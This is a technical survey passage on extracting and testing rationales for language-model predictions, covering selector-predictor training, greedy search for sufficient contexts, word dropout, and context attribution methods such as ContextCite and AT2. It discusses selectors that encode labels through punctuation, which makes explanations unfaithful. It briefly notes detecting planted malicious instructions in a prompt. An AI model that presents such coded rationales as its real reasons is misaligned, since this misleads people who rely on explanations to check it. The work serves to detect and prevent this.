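
*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an invented review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer finds the film interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A selector could treat the mention of Iran as a sign of a negative review and then pass only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which will also classify the review as negative. The rationale looks sensible and the predictor did use it, but the decision came from "Iran". This matters most for someone who wants to dispute the decision, because the rationale doesn't show them that the model relied on that word.

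### Answers encoded in the selection

The selector can also encode the answer in what it selects. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector whose rationale is just a full stop for every positive review and just a comma for every negative one, although nearly every review contains both. The predictor only has to learn which mark goes with which label, and if the selector classifies the reviews perfectly, so do the two models together.

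The training objective prefers this arrangement. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.01 and that an honest predictor is 95% sure of a positive label after seeing the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The scores for this review are:

| Kept words | Probability of the right label | Objective (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The six-word phrase | 0.95 | −0.11 |
| A full stop, used as a code | 1.00 | −0.01 |
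| Nothing | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The code is both shorter and more certain. It also has a perfect sufficiency score, since the predictor needs nothing else.

The code can rely on word position alone. For example, a selector could keep the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves more generally that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as classes, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature, because the choice of feature identifies the class. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that in a broad class of cases, selector-predictor pairs that pass information through the pattern of deletions reach a lower training loss than the pair the designer intended, so better optimization would not solve the problem and could make it worse.

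To find out whether trained models do this, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict each model's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without any of the words. These are the percentages of decisions predicted correctly:

| How the model was trained | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Random guessing) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Sampling, as in Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 69.1 | 41.4 |
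| Kumaraswamy selector | 62.8 | – | 42.4 |
| Selector and predictor separately | 52.2 | 54.2 | 35.4 |

The positions carry some information about the decision, and more when the two networks train together. Counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and kept words gave similar results. On long movie reviews, such counts predicted 57.8% of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model when taken from the rationale, and 51.2% when taken from the full text.

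As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, none of this proves that the predictor used these signals. A selector that chose words only for their meaning would also produce positions that correlate with the label if, say, angry reviewers tend to put their verdict in the first sentence. A more direct test would keep the selected positions but replace the words there with neutral ones. If the predictions stayed the same, the words were not the reason for them.

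### A second predictor for the unselected words

A selector that keeps only a full stop leaves all the real evidence behind. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* takes advantage of this by adding a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. The selector has to help the first predictor and hinder the second. If $L_p$ and $L_c$ are the errors of the two predictors, the selector pays an extra cost of

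$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0)$$

which is zero only when the complement predictor does worse by a margin of at least $h$.

The paper tests this on a selector that is especially prone to using a code, because it first classifies the full review and then chooses words with its own answer as an input. The task was to predict whether a review was positive about a beer's look, using 10% of the words. A classifier given the full review was right 87.6% of the time.

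| Model | Accuracy | Selected words in the right sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Lei and colleagues, with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Selector that classifies first | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Selector that classifies first, with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Without the complement predictor, classifying before selecting the rationale gave the best accuracy but the worst rationales. On shorter texts that discussed only appearance, a separate classifier still reached 85.8% accuracy using the words this selector had left out, compared with 83.1% using the words left out by a random selection. The selector had therefore captured less of the useful evidence than chance would have. Adding the complement predictor lowered the accuracy from the left-out words to 73.6%.

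A complement predictor forces the evidence into the rationale, but it can't force the first predictor to use it. In the example above, the selector could keep the six-word phrase and a full stop. The complement predictor would then have no evidence left, while the first predictor could ignore the phrase and use the full stop as a code. With seven kept words and a probability of 1, the objective is −0.07, which is better than −0.11 for the phrase alone. The rationale would look convincing to a reader, apart from a stray full stop at the end.

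Other remedies give the predictor some information about the full text, or make the selector and predictor share an encoder so that they attend to similar features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) reports that no earlier method could guarantee that a selection carries no extra information about the label or the words left out.

### Correlations that the selector creates

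*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a code can arise by accident from data that contain no misleading patterns. Suppose there are 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, all with full stops, so a full stop does not help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to keep a full stop in 300 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones. Of the rationales with a full stop, 60% have a positive label. The predictor therefore learns to favour the positive label when a rationale contains a full stop. This rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

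In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, a trained model kept only one full stop from a positive review and predicted the label correctly.

For more systematic evidence, they trained a selector with only the length and continuity penalties, so that it kept an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little real evidence.

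The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first predictor did poorly on new reviews. This suggests that it memorized fragments, since this selector had no information about the labels and could link fragments to them only by chance. The 58% may also be too low, because the full-text classifier had not been trained on fragments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on random tenths of reviews was 65.7% accurate on a similar task.

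The remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means positive, the attacker will find full stops in negative reviews. Training then pushes the predictor to give the labels equal probability whenever it sees the attacker's words. The attacks usually succeeded against the ordinary system, but only about half the time with the remedy. A successful attack doesn't always expose a code, though, because many positive reviews contain a genuine complaint that the attacker could pick.

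The remedy improved agreement with human rationales in all nine beer settings. The F1 score for look rose from 48.8 to 57.8 when the model selected a tenth of the words, but the score for palate rose only 0.9 points when it selected a fifth. Liu and colleagues used one random seed for all the text experiments, so the smaller gains may be noise.

Larger networks have not solved the problem. With a tenth of the words selected, the F1 score for look was 48.8 with two small recurrent networks and 20.0 with two BERT models, although the second figure comes from another team's experiments. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that most remedies were developed on simple recurrent networks.

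### One model that classifies and selects

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) remove the incentive to encode the label in the rationale by never training the classifier on rationales. A single Transformer reads the whole text and outputs a label and, for every token, a score between 0 and 1 for each class. It learns to predict labels as any classifier does.

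To train the scores, they make two altered copies of the text. One fades the low-scoring tokens towards padding, and the other fades the high-scoring ones. The same model reads both copies, and the loss is low if it still predicts the right class from the first but not from the second. This loss changes how the model scores tokens but does not train it to classify the altered copies better, so it cannot learn that a lone full stop means positive. Their earlier method searched for a good mask separately for each text, whereas this one trains the model to find one in a single pass.

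On long movie reviews, classification F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.930 for a selector and predictor and 0.955 with a complement predictor added. Comprehensiveness was 0.851, compared with 0.210 and 0.354 for the same two models. The sufficiency gap was about the same as for the selector and predictor, but it was worse on a second dataset, of scientific abstracts (0.088 against −0.052).

The comprehensiveness result deserves somewhat less weight because the training loss rewards nearly the same quantity. The scores also come from different models, and Edin and colleagues showed that such scores are unsafe to compare without rescaling. In addition, the altered copies are unlike the texts the classifier was trained on.

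The approach also gives up the guarantee that made selection attractive. The classifier reads every word, so it may still rely on "Iran" even if that word gets a low score. The scores are a saliency map that the model has learned to produce. They are fast to compute, but they need the same tests as any other saliency map.

### A separate rationale for each output token

All these systems make one prediction per text, whereas a translation model makes one per token, and each prediction may need different words. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* why the design doesn't carry over easily to such models.

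A Transformer saves work by computing one vector for each token and reusing it in all later predictions. Suppose the rationale for the tenth token consists of tokens 2 and 7. The vector at token 7 contains information from tokens 1 to 6, so the predictor receives information about tokens that the selector excluded. The same happens on the source side. To predict "around" from *um* and *herum* alone, the model would have to encode those two words without the rest of the sentence, and then encode *dich* separately to predict "you".

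Computing separate vectors for every prediction prevents the leak, but the amount of computation then grows with the cube of the length $T$. Processing $t$ tokens takes on the order of $t^2$ pairwise comparisons, which add up to on the order of $T^3$ over all prefixes. For 1,000 tokens, one shared pass compares about half a million pairs, while separate passes over every prefix compare about 167 million.

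This figure assumes that each pass covers the whole prefix. If every rationale had at most ten tokens and the predictor processed only those, the predictor would need little computation. The selector could still share vectors, since it is allowed to read everything. The extra computation may therefore be avoidable, but the model would have to write fluent text while predicting each token from at most ten others.

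The selector could also still use a code to signal the next word to the predictor. After "Look", only a few English words are likely, and a selector that had worked out the next word could keep *Schaue* to signal "around" and the full stop to signal "about". In a longer source of 40 tokens, there are 91,390 ways to keep four, which is more than enough to give each word in a typical vocabulary its own pattern, though a predictor might struggle to learn such a large code.

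Vafa and colleagues also show that, for any fixed predictor, the best selector puts all its probability on a single selection. One can therefore skip training a selector and search directly for a good selection once the model is trained.

### Selecting content before writing

Summarization allows a compromise, selecting once for the whole output. *Neural Latent Extractive Document Summarization* (2018) gives each sentence of a document a latent variable that is 1 if the sentence belongs in the summary. Training rewards selections from which the human-written summary is easy to infer. The sum over selections is again too large to compute, so the method samples selections, starting from a pretrained selector. The selected sentences are the summary, so it is clear where its words came from.

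*EASE* (2021) jointly trains an extractor, which picks out evidence from the document, and an abstractor, which writes the summary from that evidence. With whole sentences as evidence, the summaries were as good as or only slightly worse than those of BART, a standard summarizer that reads the full document. *EASE* presents the evidence as an explanation of the summary.

The comparison with BART shows that the selected sentences are enough to write a good summary, but it doesn't test whether a particular statement in the summary depended on a particular sentence. Testing that would require changing a name or number in only one selected sentence and checking whether the summary changes to match. If the statement stayed the same, it would have come from another sentence or from what the abstractor learned in training.

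Selecting sentences only once per summary makes it much harder for the selection to act as a code for the output. There are 4,060 ways to choose three sentences from a document of 30, so the choice can carry about 12 bits of information, less than the 15 needed to identify a single word from a vocabulary of 32,000. The choice could hint at the summary's topic or tone, but most of the content has to come from the sentences themselves. However, the explanation is coarser, because every word of the summary has the same three sentences as its rationale.

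## Finding the smallest context that yields the same word

Greedy rationalization, a method by Vafa and colleagues, does not use a trained selector. For each output word, it searches the context for a small set of tokens, called a rationale, from which a trained model still predicts that word.

### The smallest sufficient set

In a sequence-to-sequence model, the context of the word $y_i$ is the source together with the target prefix. The best rationale keeps as few tokens of either kind as possible:

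$$\min_{S_x,\, S_y} \; |S_x| + |S_y| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{w} \; p(w \mid x_{S_x}, y_{S_y}) = y_i$$

Here $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the source and prefix positions that remain, and $w$ ranges over the vocabulary. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicts "constitutionality" after "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the". It makes the same prediction from "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" alone, so "on Tuesday" is unnecessary.

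The condition concerns only the top word, so a set can qualify even if its sufficiency gap is large.

An exact search tries every set of one token, then every set of two, and so on. A Transformer predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, so every set must include that token. Even so, a context of 36 tokens has 384,168 such sets of six tokens or fewer. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always solves it in time that grows only as a power of the context length.

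Even a nearly smallest set can be hard to find. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that, for neural classifiers with $n$ input features, finding a set guaranteed to be within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest is NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$. Returning the whole input is already within a factor of $n$, so no efficient method can guarantee a much better result for every network unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and a simple search may still do well on ordinary sentences.

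A stricter definition would require the prediction to stay the same whatever tokens fill the other positions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that for a basic neural network, even checking whether a given set meets this definition is intractable in general. Checking a set under Vafa and colleagues' definition takes only one run of the model, but the guarantee is weaker because the set has to produce the same prediction only when the other tokens are missing.

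### Adding one word at a time

The greedy algorithm starts with an almost empty rationale. At each step it tries adding every remaining token, keeps the one that makes the target word most probable, and stops once the target word is the model's top prediction. In Vafa and colleagues' illustration, the target word is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". These are some of the candidates for the next step:

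| Word added to "dogs" | Probability of "bark" |
|---|---|
| loud | 0.41 |
| hungry | 0.13 |
| The | 0.04 |
| and | 0.03 |

The algorithm adds "loud", which raises the probability of "bark" more than any other word would. If "bark" is now the top prediction, the search ends. If another word, such as "howl", still ranked higher with a probability of 0.45, the search would continue by trying each remaining word together with "loud" and "dogs". In translation, the candidates at every step include both source and prefix tokens. If the model itself predicted the target word, the search always ends, because the full context yields that word.

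Greedy search can also keep a word that later additions make unnecessary. Suppose that *dich* alone gives "around" a probability of 0.2, and *um* or *herum* alone gives it 0.1. Together, *um* and *herum* give it 0.9, with or without *dich*, while any other pair gives it 0.25. If "around" becomes the top prediction only above 0.5, the search adds *dich* first, then *um*, then *herum*, and returns all three words when *um* and *herum* would be enough. The algorithm has no final pass that tries deleting each word, which would remove *dich*.

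The search takes $m$ steps to find a rationale of $m$ tokens in a context of $t$ tokens, and it tests up to $t$ candidates at each step. Every candidate context has at most $m$ tokens, and attention compares them in pairs, so the search requires $O(m^3 t)$ comparisons in total. For a rationale of ten tokens in a context of 1,000, it makes about 380,000 comparisons, fewer than the million that attention over the full context requires. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a search takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction, up to a constant factor, as long as $m$ grows no faster than the cube root of $t$.

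That count covers attention only. A Transformer also processes each token separately in its feed-forward layers, and the same search would send about 55,000 tokens through them, compared with 1,000 for the full context. Explaining a word can therefore take many times as much computation as predicting it. On short test sentences with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, the search took 0.3 seconds per word, while exhaustive search took more than a minute, even when the optimal rationale had six tokens or fewer.

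There are other shortcuts besides greedy search. Hase and colleagues compared methods for finding the best explanation of a fixed size for text classifiers, giving each method the same amount of computation. Only their own method, a parallel local search, consistently beat random search. Random search is therefore a worthwhile baseline for any more sophisticated algorithm.

### Predictions from a context with gaps

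The search relies on predictions from contexts that are mostly missing. Vafa and colleagues want these predictions to be compatible with the model's predictions from complete contexts. If the second of three tokens is missing, the probability of the third should be an average over everything the second might have been:

$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2{=}k)\; p(y_2{=}k \mid y_1)$$

Suppose that after "loud" a model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.6 and "music" 0.4, and that it gives "bark" a probability of 0.5 after "loud dogs" and 0 after "loud music". Given "loud" followed by a one-word gap, a compatible model should give "bark" a probability of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Computing this average directly is infeasible for longer gaps, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two missing tokens have 2.5 billion possible combinations. The search instead gives the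 model the incomplete context and uses the resulting prediction as is.

Ordinary training does not prepare a model for input with missing words. When GPT-2 receives only the word "the", its predictions for the next word are reasonable if "the" is in the first position, but in any other position its top prediction is another "the". A search that used such predictions would reflect GPT-2's odd behavior on unusual input.

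Vafa and colleagues also tested compatibility on an artificial language for which they could compute the right answers. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. If a model sees only three digits, all of them 1, it should assign a 79% probability to the answer being 1, which is the chance that at least six of the 14 missing digits are also 1. A small Transformer with standard training did not account for this uncertainty. One trained on strings with missing digits came close to the right probabilities. The two models did equally well on complete strings.

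The remedy for a pretrained model is to fine-tune it with word dropout, which hides random parts of the context while the model learns to predict the next word. For GPT-2, Vafa and colleagues kept the full context half of the time. Otherwise they picked a random length and kept a random set of that many tokens. Hiding each token with a probability of one half would be simpler, but 99% of the resulting contexts would have between 464 and 560 of GPT-2's 1,024 tokens, and the model needs training on contexts of fewer than ten tokens because the search uses them.

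Fine-tuning took 15 hours on one graphics processor and did not make GPT-2 worse at predicting text from the full context. A German-English translation model scored 34.8 BLEU before and after fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues, who arrived at the same remedy independently, found that accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six classification datasets.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) checks whether such training works by hiding every token of a text. A classifier can then do no better than always predict the most common class. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this, so the masks affected their predictions arbitrarily. Classifiers trained on masked text passed the check.

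Gaps in the text also affect models trained to follow instructions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, deleted important words from movie-review sentences and counted a shortened text as abnormal if it was more surprising to the model than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, between 20% and 81% of the shortened texts were abnormal, depending on which method had picked the words. For a version fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3% were. A model can still make an incompatible prediction from a text that isn't abnormal, so the low figure doesn't prove that the fine-tuned version handles gaps well. The high figures are a strong reason to check how an instruction-tuned model handles gaps before searching for its smallest contexts.

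### Sentences with an irrelevant clause

Vafa and colleagues built a test in which they knew one word the rationale should contain and several it should not. They used templates based on pairs of related words, such as a country and its capital. In one template, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions in parentheses a dream about a grandmother, and then says they are staying in the capital, which GPT-2 continues with "Tokyo". The rationale should include "Japan" and leave out the dream. The test used 175 sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly both with and without the irrelevant clause.

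The methods they compared with greedy search rank all the words by attention or gradients. To turn a ranking into a rationale, they added words from the top until GPT-2 made the right prediction. The results were:

| Method | Average length in tokens | Rationales without any word from the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% |
| Attention averaged over all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| Attention in the last layer | 16.7 | 13% |
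| Size of the gradient | 22.5 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |

All the methods found the needed word at least 99% of the time. For 40 of the sentences, an exhaustive search could find the shortest possible rationale. Greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times that length, and those from averaged attention were 2.6 times. These 40 are the easy cases, because the exhaustive search could finish only when six tokens or fewer were enough. Greedy rationales were worse without fine-tuning, averaging 13.1 tokens, and only 30% of them avoided the clause.

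The comparison favors greedy search in one respect, because a ranking that takes twice as many words to restore the prediction has many more chances to include one from the clause. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) repeated the test on a smaller GPT-2 and cut every ranking off at the length of the greedy rationale. Averaged attention then avoided the clause in 71% of cases and greedy search in 67%. Attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, avoided it in 93%. However, rollout included the needed word only 36% of the time, compared with 94% for averaged attention and 100% for greedy search.

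The words with the most attention are about as relevant as the ones greedy search picks, but together they often aren't enough to yield the same word. One likely reason is that a ranking scores each word in the full context, so two words that carry the same information can both rank near the top. Greedy search would take only one of them, because it measures what a word adds to the words already chosen.

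Selecting a word from the clause is also not necessarily a mistake. The test shows that GPT-2 can do without the clause when it has the rest of the text, but in a context of seven tokens, a comma or "my" from inside the parentheses may help restore a normal sentence structure. Even the smallest sufficient set might include such a token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for example, still uses the sentences as a benchmark.

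### Joined translations and human judgements

For translation, Vafa and colleagues took 1,000 German sentences, each with their model's English translation, and joined them in random pairs. Because the model had translated each sentence separately, the rationale for a word in one translation should contain nothing from the other German sentence or its translation.

Greedy rationales contained on average 0.12 tokens from the wrong sentence on the source side and 0.12 on the target side, against 0.58 and 0.80 for averaged attention. Here too, much of the difference comes from how many tokens each method has to add before the model predicts the same word. The share of rationales with at least one wrong source token was nearly the same, at 9% for greedy search and 8% for attention, but those rationales had only one or two wrong source tokens with greedy search and about seven with attention.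 On the target side, greedy search was clearly better, with at least one wrong token in 2% of rationales, against 12% for attention.

The known answer is slightly uncertain because the model originally translated each sentence separately, whereas the rationales explain its predictions from the joined text, where it could actually be using a word from the other sentence.

Two further tests measure plausibility. On 500 sentence pairs with hand-marked word alignments, the source half of a greedy rationale had an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for averaged attention. Both are poor scores for an aligner. Kobayashi and colleagues had measured 0.48 for plain attention weights in another German-English model, where they linked each word only to its top position. A sufficient set has to include whatever restores the prediction, whereas annotators mark only translations. The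 first source token chosen by greedy search matched a human link 64% of the time, compared with 66% for averaged attention, so someone who only wants an alignment gains nothing from the search.

The scores also depend on reference translations. If a reference word is not the model's top prediction even with the full context, there may be no set of tokens that satisfies the definition.

The other test used 107 passages from Lambada, a collection of story excerpts whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. One volunteer ranked the 15 words most useful for guessing the last word. A second volunteer saw those words one at a time and guessed after each. The words shown up to the first correct guess became the human rationale, which averaged six words.

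Greedy rationales averaged 17.9 tokens and matched the human ones with an F1 score of 0.35. Rationales from averaged attention had a mean length of 48.7 tokens and scored 0.28, although their first five tokens matched the human rationales better than the first five from greedy search did. GPT-2 needed about three times as much text as the volunteers did, which may be as much because it is less able to process stories as because of any fault in the search.

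### Which model does the rationale explain?

Greedy search explains the model fine-tuned with word dropout, and Zhao and Shan object that its rationales may not reflect how the original model reasons. Two models can translate equally well while relying on different words, so an unchanged BLEU score doesn't resolve this objection. The simplest solution is to use the fine-tuned model for translation too, so that the output and its explanation come from the same network. Since translation quality didn't suffer, there is little reason not to do this for a model of this size. But users who can access a model only through a company's interface usually can't fine-tune it this way, and fine-tuning the largest models is expensive.

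Another approach fills the gaps with plausible text instead of changing the model. Zhao and Shan's own method, ReAGent, repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with guesses from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. It raises a token's score when replacing that token lowers the probability of the target word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a second language model to rewrite the important words, and at most 11% of the rewritten texts were abnormal for the instruction-tuned Gemma. However, the replacement can restore the deleted information. If the rest of the sentence makes *herum* easy to guess, the replacement may be *herum* again, and the word will seem unimportant.

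Bassan and colleagues criticize random dropout for a different reason: it ignores which tokens matter and how many should be hidden, which could hurt the model's performance. They train a classifier to output both a label and a subset of the input tokens that is sufficient for that label. A BERT classifier for movie reviews kept 29% of the tokens on average, and it gave the same label in 98% of cases when the other tokens were masked. On a task with pairs of sentences, the label stayed the same in 96% of cases, compared with 49% for the best search method on an ordinary BERT, although the trained subsets were three times as large. Producing a subset takes the trained classifier about a millisecond because it doesn't need to search.

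However, this training teaches the classifier to predict its own label from its own selection. When a selector and predictor are trained this way, the selector's choice of tokens can become a code for the label, such as a full stop for every positive review. Random dropout avoids this because it chooses which tokens to hide independently of the answer.

### Enough is not the same as used

Even a perfect search on a compatible model finds only one sufficient set, and there may be several of the same size. If *um* and *herum* each suffice for "around", a reader who sees only *herum* may conclude that *um* played no part. One can look for alternatives by deleting the rationale from the context and searching again. A second sufficient set would show that the context contains the same evidence twice.

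A sufficient set may not be what caused the model to predict a word, because the model computed the word from the full context and the search shows only what it predicts from a few tokens. A model might predict "Tokyo" from "Japan" and "capital" alone, but use other words when it has the whole passage. The risk is greatest for common words, because many fragments of English make "the" or "of" the top prediction. A very short rationale for such a word is therefore weak evidence of what the model used.

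Deleting or changing words in the full context gives better evidence that the model used them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to predict whether removing certain tokens would change an answer, and what the new answer would be. The training examples come from actual deletions, so this method can reduce computation but can't replace deletions entirely.

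### Searches on later models

Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, applied greedy rationalization and word dropout without modification to two models that write code. Across thousands of predictions by the smaller model, the rationales contained indentation and punctuation far more often than loops or conditions. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on shallow cues. But these are raw counts, and indentation is much more common in Python than loops are, so a fair comparison would divide each count by how often that kind of token occurs in the context.

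They also asked 37 people with programming experience to mark the tokens responsible for ten outputs. The overlap between these tokens and the models' rationales (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set) was 0.07 for Python and 0.31 for Java. Eight of the ten outputs contained errors, which people may have had no good way to explain, so we would expect low agreement even if the rationales were faithful.

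In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler search to larger language models. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only the most recent tokens, then added earlier ones until the model confidently predicted the right word. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough in 75–80% of cases. The smallest sufficient set can't be larger than this stretch of tokens, which is itself sufficient. They included only words that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context, so the share for all words may well be lower.

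A second version of the search required the same top word and also required the probabilities of all the candidate words to stay close to those from the full context. This took more text, and with the strictest threshold, many cases in shorter documents needed nearly all of the text. So a short context can yield the same word while the rest of the text still affects how probable the alternatives are. That matters for systems that pick words at random according to their probabilities, as many chatbots do.

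Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested the largest models so far, with up to 72 billion parameters, in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*. They shortened a prompt by deletion instead of building up a rationale from nothing. The prompt contained a worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their algorithm, delta debugging, comes from software testing. It cuts the text into pieces, tries each piece alone, then tries the text without each piece, and keeps any shorter version that works. If none works, it cuts the text into smaller pieces. A version counted as working if the model produced the same formulas for two pairs of requests on each of two runs.

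On average, the search could remove 65% of the example's characters without changing the word. It kept most of the identifiers and formulas and removed the ordinary prose. The share removed ranged from 38% for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to 87% for a Llama model with 70 billion. Size alone doesn't explain this range, because the search could remove more for Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, than for the Mistral model. Only some of the shortened prompts also yielded the same word on other models, so what remains is partly specific to the model used in the search.

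Delta debugging returns a 1-minimal result, meaning that removing any single remaining piece changes the output, but the result need not be the smallest possible. If piece A is enough by itself, and so are B and C together, the algorithm can end with B and C, since it can't remove either one alone. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that for decision trees, under the stricter definition of sufficiency, finding a set with nothing left to remove is easy but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Alfageeh and colleagues also ran the models on heavily cut text without fine-tuning them for it. This is fine for someone who wants a shorter prompt, because the shortened prompt is the one they will use. As an explanation of how the model handled the original prompt, however, the result has the same weakness as greedy search on GPT-2 without word dropout.

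## Attributing long outputs to a prompt

Greedy search finds a separate rationale for every output token. This is too much detail when a language model answers questions from supplied documents, since the prompt may have thousands of words and the answer several sentences. Users usually want to know which sentences or passages led to a whole statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this problem context attribution and distinguish it from ordinary citation, which looks for text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence led to the false statement even though no text supports it.

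### Scoring parts by removing them

Context attribution divides the context into parts, such as sentences, and measures how removing some of them changes the log-probability of a fixed response. This log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and computing it takes one run of the model for each removal. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time and scores it by the resulting drop in log-probability.

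In an invented example, a model answers a question about a small-town bridge from three sentences. Sentences 1 and 2 both give the year it opened, and sentence 3 describes the ceremony. The answer has a log-probability of −10.00 with the full document, −10.20 without sentence 1, −10.10 without sentence 2, and −10.15 without sentence 3. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15. Removing sentences 1 and 2 together lowers the log-probability to −16.00, but their individual scores are small because when one is removed, the other still gives the year.

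ContextCite instead removes a random subset of the parts, half of them on average, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the result from which parts remained, and uses the model's weights as the scores. If sentence 3 always adds 0.15, a least-squares fit to all eight possible versions of the document gives weights of 3.05, 2.95 and 0.15, correctly ranking the two sentences with the year highest. However, the 3.05 is an average of two effects, since removing sentence 1 lowers the log-probability by 0.20 if sentence 2 is present and by 5.90 if it is absent.

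To make this practical, ContextCite fits the log-odds of the response, which are close to its log-probability when the response is improbable, as most long responses are. It also uses a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and text similarity at attributing summaries and answers from two small language models. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

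*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) measures a prompt token's importance by replacing it rather than deleting it. The method compares the response's probability under the original prompt with its average probability over every token that could take the same position, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. As with ReAGent's replacements, this makes a word seem unimportant if it is easy to guess from its neighbors.

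### Two measures of a good score

The top-$k$ drop is comprehensiveness measured in log-probability, or how far the log-probability falls when the $k$ highest-scoring parts are removed. In the example, both methods rank sentence 1 first, so both have a top-1 drop of 0.20. For $k = 2$, the fitted weights rank sentences 1 and 2 highest, and removing them gives a drop of 6.00. Leave-one-out ranks sentences 1 and 3 highest, so sentence 2, which contains the year, stays in the prompt and the drop is only 0.35.

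The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests whether the scores predict the effects of new random removals. For each removal, the tester adds up the scores of the parts that remain, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities. A perfect ranking has an LDS of 1. These are four removals in the example:

| Sentences kept | Log-probability | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of fitted weights |
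|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | −10.10 | 0.35 | 3.20 |
| 1 and 2 | −10.15 | 0.30 | 6.00 |
| 2 | −10.35 | 0.10 | 2.95 |
| 3 | −16.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each method puts one neighboring pair in the wrong order, so both have an LDS of 0.8. But the fitted weights reverse two cases that differ by 0.05, while leave-one-out reverses two that differ by 5.65. Because the LDS uses only ranks, the trivial mistake lowers it as much as the serious one, which is a good reason to report the top-$k$ drop as well.

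### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs a new set of runs for every statement. Attention weights are already available, but averaging them over all heads is unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use removals to learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, scores a part $s$ as

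$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h \, \text{Attn}_h(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_h(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.30 and passage B 0.05, while a second head gives them 0.02 and 0.60. Averaging the heads favors B, by 0.325 to 0.16. If removals show that the first head is a much better guide, the coefficients might be 0.9 and 0.1, and A then leads by 0.272 to 0.105.

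Training starts from equal coefficients, which is the same as average attention. For each of 2,000 examples, the method hides random sets of tokens 32 times and records the log-odds of the response. It adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as strongly as possible with these log-odds. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model.

After training, scoring a new response needs no removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring took less than half the time of a single run, even when the system had to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 statements, training and scoring together take less compute than making 32 removals per statement.

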